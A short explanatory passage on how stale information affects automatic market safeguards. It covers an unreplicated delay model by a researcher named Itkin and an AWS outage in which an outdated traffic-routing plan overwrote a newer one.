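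This is an unreplicated model by a single independent researcher. Its steps don't correspond to any particular clock time, and its learning agents are far simpler than language models. Itkin also cites earlier work on a class of models that stay stable whatever the delay. The result is a reason to test an automatic response with realistic delays, but not a basis for choosing a safe delay in a real market.

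Outdated information also started the AWS outage. One program confirmed that it had the newest plan for directing traffic, but then took so long to apply it that other programs had produced and applied newer ones. The old plan overwrote a newer one, and a cleanup program then deleted the old plan, which left customers unable to connect. An automatic limit on orders could check the age of its data immediately before acting, but if it did not act on old data, slow telemetry would leave the market unprotected.
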